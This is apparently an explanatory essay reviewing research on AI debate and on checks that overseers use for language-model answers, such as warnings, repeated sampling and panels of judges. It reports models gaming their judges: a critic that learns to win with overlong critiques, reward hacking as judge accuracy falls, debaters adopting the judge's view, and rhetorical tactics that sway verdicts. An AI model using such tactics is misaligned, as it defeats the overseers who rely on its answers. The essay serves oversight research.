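An honest debater can lose by failing to find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified this "obfuscated arguments" problem in debates between people, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that the dishonest side could build a long, complicated argument that the honest side had no simple way to rebut.

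Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 20 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he knows a step must be wrong, but he can't tell which, and Alice may not know either. If he has to challenge one step and picks at random, he has a 5% chance of finding the wrong one. Otherwise Alice successfully defends a true step, and the judge sees Bob lose.

One solution is to make Alice write out the full argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge looks at only one small part.

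*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the two models different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice then has to choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

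In the 20-step example, if exactly one step is false and neither model can locate it, each step is 95% likely to be true. Bob can give every step that probability, and Alice can't show that he is wrong about any of them. But her conclusion needs all 20 steps to be true, so it is certainly false. Bob can therefore win without finding the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this procedure:

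- An honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator if the argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion.
- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation, even if the prover's argument is unstable.

Requiring arguments to be stable means that some correct ones lose. A valid 20-step proof is unstable if its conclusion fails whenever any one step fails, because slight doubts about each step can add up to serious doubt about the whole. A case that rests on many separate tests can be stable because it survives the failure of a few. In the paper's example of a model that writes software, the prover would have to supply enough tests to make the program convincing even when no single test is.

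The main theorem in the paper's first version had an error caused by the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. The theorem assumes that people correctly answer the simple questions at the end of the debate. It deals with arguments too tangled for an honest model to refute, but not with judges who can follow the arguments and still prefer the wrong one.

### Early experiments with human judges

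Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. The judge can usually ask questions. Researchers typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time and assign the two debaters opposite answers, although Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers.

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues asked people difficult questions about long stories and gave them only a short time to look at the text. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve their answers.

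Julian Michael and colleagues obtained better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The debaters were skilled people who could quote from the story. The judges couldn't read it, but they could ask questions and decide when to stop. Michael and colleagues attributed the difference from the earlier study to the longer debates, the judges' questions and the larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judges. They did not find the same benefit when GPT-4 did the debating.

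In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that were hidden from the judges. Non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests that persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

Debate is unusually well suited to questions about a story the judge can't read, because an honest debater can settle the question by quoting a sentence from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the story. Some of the benefit may therefore come from finding the evidence rather than from exposing bad reasoning. Finding the evidence would still help an overseer who has only an hour to read a 200-page document.

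### Debates about disputed claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have strong views. The 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued the cases over three rounds, using reference material, and judges could ask questions. Before and after the discussion, each judge decided whether the claim was true.

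| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups of judges. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only for judges with mainstream beliefs, partly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. When a consultant argued against a correct initial answer, these judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time.

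Across all the consultancy sessions combined, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still accepted most of its wrong answers.

This comparison depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and judges had reacted the same way, the judges would have been correct about 79% of the time, more often than the judges of debates. Consultancy is a fair test of protection against a model that may be arguing for either side, but it is a poor guide to everyday use of an accurate chatbot.

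Rahman and colleagues also had two language models identify the debaters' methods of persuasion. Both models found debaters using conflicting evidence in about 67% of the debates, but pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%. The models may have missed some cases, and short arguments from GPT-4o may contain few contradictions to point out. Still, the results suggest that these debates helped judges mainly by giving them evidence for the other side. That fits the findings on human liars, where an account's agreement with independent evidence was a much better cue than its internal consistency.

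### The largest study with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each made three statements of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false claim before and after reading the debate, and each person judged only one debate.

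| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion between people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

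The starting figures are near 50% because there were two options and the judges were not experts. Carro and colleagues also made sure about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably choose a statement that fits this belief, such as one describing American policy as only research. A false belief can push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

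Unusually few of the judges in the main debate experiment answered correctly before the debate. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Ninety-two people guessing would get 38 or fewer right about 6% of the time, so bad luck may explain part of the low starting score. If so, some improvement was likely even without a useful debate, because people who guess badly once tend to do better when they guess again.

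A fairer estimate combines the three groups that judged the same claim before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a gain of roughly ten points instead of sixteen. That is still encouraging, since consultancy brought no gain. But final accuracy in the main debate experiment was only nine points higher than after consultancy, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size.

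An accuracy of 57.6% is far from reliable, and only slightly better than the 54% that people average when judging lies. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would reward the false answer in about 42 debates out of 100.

Highly confident judges were right more often. Among those who had judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But only 27.6% of judges were that confident, so an overseer who accepted only their verdicts would leave most cases undecided.

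### Panels of human judges

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues' results support this, though they got the votes by reanalysing judgements from their other experiments rather than by testing new groups. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points over an ordinary majority vote. The reported percentages are consistent with 72 groups, so this would be a difference of two groups.

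People were no more accurate after discussing the debate (62.2%) than after reading it (63.0%). In groups of one person and two models, human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes. If judges are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). For p = 57.6%, that is about 61%. A majority vote would need about 70 such judges to be right 90% of the time.

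Real panels probably won't do even that well, because every member reads the same debate and a misleading argument may persuade them all. A more varied panel might reduce the problem, but it can't remove a weakness that nearly all readers share.

### Tactics that work on judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a debater can gain an advantage from how it presents its case. For each of four detective stories, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the stories, and the debaters could interpret the facts but not invent new ones.

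The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tactics, choosing the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others. This gave them 64 altered debates to use alongside four originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit. The table shows how much each tactic moved verdicts towards the side that used it.

| Tactic | Shift in verdicts (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
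|---|---|---|
| Making the argument longer | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring judges on early information | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Using technical jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Using logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect was statistically significant, but none of the separate effects was. The study also found no evidence that one tactic worked better than another. It therefore shows that presentation can sway the judge of a debate, but not which kind of presentation does.

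Only one of the four tactics, making arguments longer, directly tests a cue such as length, consistency or fluency. Even that test doesn't isolate length, because the longer arguments also contained an additional supporting reason. Fallacies come closest to inconsistency, but a false choice between two options is bad reasoning, not a contradiction. Jargon might make a speaker sound more competent but also make the text harder to read. The study didn't compare consistent arguments with inconsistent ones, or fluent arguments with clumsy ones.

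The size of the effect also depends on how Liu and colleagues chose the debates. They showed each altered version to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away. Tactics in ordinary debates would probably be less effective. But training rewards whatever wins, so a trained debater might discover more effective ones.

The tactics helped whichever side used them. If both debaters learn to write longer arguments, the advantages may cancel out, and the judge will just have more to read. Judging gets worse when the tactic helps the dishonest side more, for example when the honest debater has only one short, decisive point to make.

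The judges' choices depended more on who spoke first than on who was right. They chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it accused the real culprit and 59% when it accused an innocent suspect, so their overall accuracy was about 52%, close to guessing. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, and with only four stories, the first speakers may have had the stronger cases. The researchers had also picked the innocent suspect whom readers of each story most often blamed. The study had no comparison group without a debate, so these figures don't show that debate failed to help.

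After giving their verdict, only 30% of judges correctly said which side had used a tactic, and 11% named the right tactic. Judges who identified the side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a tactic may have helped judges resist it, but judges who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on matters such as motive. Nobody told them what to focus on, so the gap may exist because better judges tended to choose physical evidence. It would be worth testing whether telling judges to focus on it helps.

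### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Debate would be safer if models argued less convincingly for claims they believed were false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this with 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models each question several times in different wordings and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. The models then argued both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

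All four models were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared arguments from the same model without knowing which side that model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to include more evidence. Models both judged the debates and rated the arguments, so the study doesn't show how human readers would respond. If people rated the arguments the same way, clarity would be a poor guide to whether a model believed what it was saying.

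Sincere arguments may also have won because the judge already agreed with them. The judge usually chose the same side of a question whichever models were debating, which suggests that it already favoured that side, and the debaters may have learned similar opinions. None of these questions has a known correct answer, so the result doesn't show whether sincere arguments lead the judge to the truth.

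When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone whose views opposed the models' own, the models often chose to defend the judge's view instead. A model whose goal is to win may therefore agree with the judge, which removes the disagreement that a debate needs.

### Model judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer in training, so developers are likely to have models do much of the judging. Results for model judges are mixed and don't predict how well human judges will do.

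In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% when the researchers had not given it any beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that change was not statistically significant. Both judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little and could lead them to abandon a correct answer. In panels of copies of one model, judges with the right answer switched to a wrong majority's answer more often than judges with a wrong answer switched to a right majority's.

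Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The tasks were programming and logic puzzles, and the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. Debate helped when the opponent was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the opponent's objections. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to take the opponent's word for an objection and checked less than it had without an opponent. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

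Human overseers might make the same mistake when judging a debate. If they ask which of two confident models sounds more credible, they are still relying on the same cues. One model's objection to the other is more useful if it points to something the overseer can check.

### Debate as training, and the need for word limits

Judge hacking is a greater danger when a model trains on thousands of verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit any error the judge makes regularly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on the verdicts of model judges and found that the judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell.

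Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques of its own solutions, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

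Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at recognising correct solutions. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy from falling is probably the greater benefit, since developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

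This worked only with a limit on the length of the critiques. In early trials without one, the critic, which was meant to protect the judge, learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer text. It wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that went over. They expect debate training usually to lead to this kind of judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

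A word limit makes length less useful as a tactic, but it doesn't stop the critic from misleading the judge. The trained critic seldom acknowledged that a solution was correct, even when instructed to, and it often objected to small ambiguities in the question. Other weaknesses also remain, since in one of Wang's experiments the wrong answers that fooled the judge were fluent and about as long as those that didn't.

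Short critiques also leave less room to explain a subtle error. A critic may need 300 words to show why step 14 of a proof fails, while the model defending the proof can call the step obvious in ten. Kenton and colleagues accept this drawback of their method and suggest stronger judges or other ways to balance the debate. They tested only mathematics, with a model as the judge, so it is unknown whether the same limits would protect a person.

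## Which checks work better than judging consistency and fluency?

A reader who can't rely on how an answer reads can still check it. Some checks, such as warnings, only change how the reader approaches the answer. Others add information, such as more answers from the model, evidence from other sources or the opinions of other judges.

Most of the people in the experiments below were students or paid online participants rather than working overseers. Overseers may know more and take more care, but they may also have more answers to check.

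### Warnings

The easiest check to use is a notice that an answer may be wrong. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested one with 419 Americans, who each read 18 answers written by GPT-3.5. Six were true, six had minor fabrications and six had major ones. In one case, the true answer gave a colour as white, the minor fabrication changed it to pale violet, and the major one changed it to neon green. About half the participants saw the notice with every answer.

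Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. An error counts as recognised if they gave the answer a 1 or a 2.

| Answers | Mean rating, no warning | Mean rating, warning | Errors recognised, no warning | Errors recognised, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Minor fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered people's ratings of fabricated answers but not of true ones, so it did more than make them suspicious in general. But warned readers still failed to recognise about two-thirds of the minor fabrications, and they liked and shared answers about as often as people who saw no warning.

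The experiment probably made the warning look more useful than it would be in daily life. Two-thirds of the answers contained fabrications, and participants had to rate every answer for accuracy. Regular users see the same warning beside answers that are mostly right, and may stop noticing it. An overseer also can't use a warning that appears with every answer to decide which ones to check.

A warning can instead describe the bias it is meant to prevent. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants that people tend to believe repeated statements and asked them to avoid doing so. This warning reduced the effect. However, people can often remember whether they have seen a statement before, while they may find it harder to notice how much good prose is influencing them.

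### Learning to distrust fluency

Practice can change how people interpret a cue such as ease of reading. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) had participants judge easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them each time whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in colours that stood out. Participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, and were more likely to believe the faint ones. They had learned to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood, and they also applied this to repeated statements.

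Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that students had more trouble learning to distrust repeated statements than clearly coloured ones. They gave 45 students feedback on 60 easy statements. For some students, the false statements were the ones in clear colours, and for others they were the ones they had seen before. Afterwards, the students trained on colour called 51% of faint statements true and 46% of clear ones. Those trained on repetition still called more of the repeated statements true (62%) than the new ones (54%).

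In a second experiment, 21 students learned to distrust clear colours and then judged statements that varied in both colour and repetition. They called 69% of faint statements true and 62% of clear ones, so the training had worked. But they still called 74% of repeated statements true, compared with 57% of new ones. Silva and colleagues suggest that repetition is harder to unlearn because people hear true statements more often than false ones.

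This kind of training could also teach readers the wrong lesson about language models. If a model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, readers should ignore fluency. Someone who has learned to distrust fluency would reject right answers for being well written. Silva and colleagues trained people to trust fluency or to distrust it, but not to ignore it.

### Can overseers get the feedback they need?

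People can learn how far to trust a chatbot if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer, and others mostly or always argued for the wrong one. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Those who got no feedback followed helpful chatbots 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time.

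Smaller differences between chatbots were harder to learn. The first experiment, with 123 students, included a chatbot that was right half the time. Even when students received feedback, this chatbot was not significantly less persuasive than the one that was always right (p = .086), although it changed their confidence by 14 points less. Five conversations would hardly be enough to distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. Participants also learned how much to trust a chatbot in general, which is less useful than knowing which of its answers are wrong.

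Some overseers get quick feedback, such as a programmer who runs a model's code and sees within seconds that it fails. But a lawyer who approves a model's summary of a contract may learn of a mistake only if the parties end up in court, and perhaps not even then. Such feedback is also misleading, because an undiscovered error looks like a correct answer. The lawyer could therefore come to trust summaries whose mistakes are hard to find.

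An organisation could mix answers it already knows to be right or wrong into the ones overseers check, and then tell them how they did. This takes time away from real work, and it helps only if the test cases contain the same kinds of error as the real ones. A new version of the model could also make what overseers have learned out of date.

### Asking the same question several times

Asking a model the same question in several separate chats provides information that a single answer can't. A method called semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, measures how much the answers disagree. As *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) explains, the idea is that an uncertain model is more likely to give answers with different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a simple version:

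1. Ask the model the same question K times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" belong together.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by K to get the group's share, p.
4. Calculate p × ln(p) for each group, add up the results and reverse the sign. This gives the entropy, which is 0 if all the answers agree and ln(K) if they all differ. Dividing it by ln(K) gives a score from 0 to 1.

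Suppose a user asks a model ten times when a small museum opened. The table shows four possible results.

| Ten answers | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1931 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine 1931, one 1934 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Six 1931, three 1934, one 1928 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 | 1 |

Without the second step, ten ways of writing "1931" could count as ten different answers.

The method works best when the model is guessing. If its training text contained little about the museum, several years may be about equally probable, and its answers will vary. But if the model learned a wrong year from its training text, it may give that year all ten times. The score will then be 0, just as it would be if the model gave the correct year every time.

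Such errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when a small Llama 3 model got reading questions wrong, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times in about 12% of cases. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some sets of questions, when all the answers agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time.

The 12% is the share of errors that the method misses, while "nearly half" is the share of unanimous answers that are errors. Suppose ten answers all agree for 12% of the questions a model gets wrong and 75% of those it gets right (the 75% is invented). Agreement is then 6.25 times as likely when the model is right as when it is wrong. For a model that gets 50% of such questions right, agreement raises the probability that an answer is correct to 86%. For a model that gets only 10% right, it raises the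 probability to 41%, so most unanimous answers would still be wrong.

In this example, agreement between separate answers is much better evidence than the absence of contradictions in one text, but an overseer still needs to know how good the model is at the subject. The amount of randomness also matters, and *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models gave more of their wrong answers with apparent certainty when the researchers reduced it.

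Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and sorting them into groups takes up to 45 comparisons. A long report takes more work to check than a single answer about a date, because someone must first divide the report into separate claims. These studies compare the scores with known answers, so they don't show whether overseers make better decisions when they see the scores.

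Rewording a question can reveal some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In a "semantic illusion", the model answers the original question wrongly but gets at least one equivalent wording right. A user who tries five wordings may then see conflicting answers, though the conflict won't show which answer is right. In a "confabulation", the model confidently answers every wording wrongly, so rewording won't lead it to the right answer.

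### Asking follow-up questions

A user can ask a model unexpected questions, as police interviewers do with suspects. For example, if the model has said that the museum opened in 1931, the user can ask in a new chat how old the museum was in 1960. An answer of "26" would conflict with the earlier answer, because it implies that the museum opened in 1934.

Unexpected questions may expose a model that guesses the museum's opening year, just as they expose a suspect's unprepared lies. But a model that has learned the wrong year is more like an honest witness with a mistaken memory, because it can answer every question about the museum's age consistently and still be wrong.

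Interviewers also question suspects separately so that they can't compare notes. If a user asks the follow-up in the same chat, the model can fit its new answer to the old one. Challenging the model is also a poor test, because many models give up correct answers when a user argues with them.

A longer conversation can even make a wrong answer more convincing. Jones and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot persuaded people considerably more than a one-line hint giving the same answer. They told their chatbots which answer to argue for, so the result applies most directly to models meant to persuade.

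Follow-up questions seem to help a little when the model can look things up. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that could search the web and whose first answer was wrong half the time. People were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than usual (p = .037). Part of the benefit may have come from the search results rather than from any contradictions the follow-up questions exposed. On questions where the first answer was wrong, the number of messages made no significant difference to accuracy.

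### Comparing the answer with outside evidence

Agreement with independent evidence is the best kind of consistency for spotting human liars, and it is also useful for checking models. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared checking claims against independent evidence with reading a model's explanation. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were true, and each group had a different kind of help.

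Some groups read ten passages that a search program had found on Wikipedia. Others read an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which was given the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly. One group read "contrastive" explanations, in which ChatGPT argued both for and against the claim.

| Help | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
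| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 56% |

(The columns refer to ChatGPT's verdict in the ordinary explanation, which the groups with no help, passages alone or contrastive explanations did not see.)

People were almost equally accurate overall whether they read passages (73%) or explanations (74%). But those who read explanations were much worse at judging the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. They were also faster, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

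Whether explanations or passages work better depends on how often the model is right. At the percentages in the table, explanations give higher overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, readers would be correct about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. An overseer whose job is to catch the model's errors should still prefer passages, because people correctly judged 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong when they had passages, compared with 35% when they had explanations.

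Evidence also changed how people found mistakes. When people who had only an explanation correctly rejected it, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41%). People who also had the passages mostly relied on them (64%) and mentioned contradictions much less often (16%). Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found errors by comparing an AI system's explanation with the evidence.

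Passages help only if they contain the relevant facts. The search program found all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. People took slightly longer when they saw the explanation with the passages than when they saw the passages alone, and Si and colleagues found no clear overall benefit from adding the explanation.

### Arguments for and against an answer

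Contrastive explanations argue both for and against a claim, but neither side can reply to the other. In Si and colleagues' study, these explanations made people less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors but also less accurate when it was right. Many participants chose the side that seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could make a false claim look well supported. For example, it agreed that a baseball manager ranked third for career wins when he ranked fifth.

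Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a similar idea on university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school but could not easily solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from a model, half of them wrong, and earned money for correct judgements. Each group had 25 people.

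| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this, because people who read the full reasoning did about as well. Their d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.58, compared with 0.54 for two-sided arguments and 0.19 for the answer alone. The main difference between the first two groups is that people who read the two-sided arguments were less willing to accept answers in general. With about 200 judgements in each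 group, even the improvement over the answer alone could be due to chance.

Two-sided arguments may still suit an overseer for whom accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. They take little effort to produce and don't require a search. But the reader still has to choose between two fluent texts, and may pick the false one if it is better written.

### Do people use the tools they have?

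Evidence only helps readers who look at it. The study by Liao and Sundar that McVerry describes also tested ways of encouraging people to check claims. Its 477 participants received false health information from a chatbot, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the claim, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no way to check.

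Trust in the chatbot fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those who had the choice did. Seeing the icon was not enough, unlike seeing the written notice in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, where people were already rating accuracy. All the information was false, so the study shows that checking makes people more sceptical of false claims, but it did not test whether checking also lowers their trust in true ones. The method also depends on the tool being right.

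Requiring a check ensures that everyone clicks, but it slows them down on every answer. When checking is optional, many people never do it. Yazan and colleagues placed a web search button beneath their chatbot and recorded which pages participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and participants were not noticeably more likely to check when the answer was wrong.

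Searching did not clearly help either, since the number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict their accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers. The results may differ because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which many websites are misleading.

One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of elephants is more famous, and many web pages give elephants as the first. The chatbot may answer "elephants" because of such pages, and a user who then finds one may mistake it for independent confirmation. An overseer needs to find the original studies or at least compare their dates.

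### Adding more judges

Someone who doesn't want to search can ask other models to judge the answer and accept the majority verdict. This helps little if all the votes come from one model, because the errors are highly correlated (Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97).

Yang and colleagues predict how such votes turn out by letting a judge's chance of being right vary from question to question. The chances follow a beta distribution with parameters p × s and (1 − p) × s, where p is the average accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is high, the judge is almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on the rest, so further votes mostly repeat the first one. The table applies this formula to an invented judge that is right 70% of the time.

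| Correlation between errors (ρ) | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

A correlation of only 0.2 removes about half the benefit of voting, and a correlation of 0.7 removes almost all of it. Yang and colleagues found similar results on their set of tricky pairs, where the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Using five votes takes five times as much computation and could make an overseer too confident in a unanimous verdict.

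Using different models as judges doesn't make their errors independent either. All the judges on one of Yang and colleagues' panels were given the same instructions and the same two answers, so they could all miss the same flaw, as could people who read the same debate.

Letting a weak judge discuss its verdict with a stronger one changed the results much more than voting did. But one such pair was 89.7% accurate, and the stronger judge alone was 90.0% accurate, so there was no reason to include the weaker one. Some of the changes may also have been artefacts of the program, which recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first verdict.

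People sometimes use a second chatbot as an informal judge. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, but each participant was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more tools. Consulting more tools may therefore have helped less than it seems, and people who use several may simply be better at finding answers.

An easier test is to show a model judge the same two answers again in the opposite order. When Yang and colleagues did this, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, a stronger judge, changed 14.7%. The overseer then knows not to rely on the verdicts that changed, but the others may still be wrong for another reason, such as the judge preferring longer answers.

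A second judge is more useful if it has information the first one lacked. For example, one model can read a program while another runs it on unusual inputs, or one can read a contract summary while another searches the contract for clauses the summary left out. The two models can still make the same mistake, but a failed test or a missing clause gives the overseer something specific to check.
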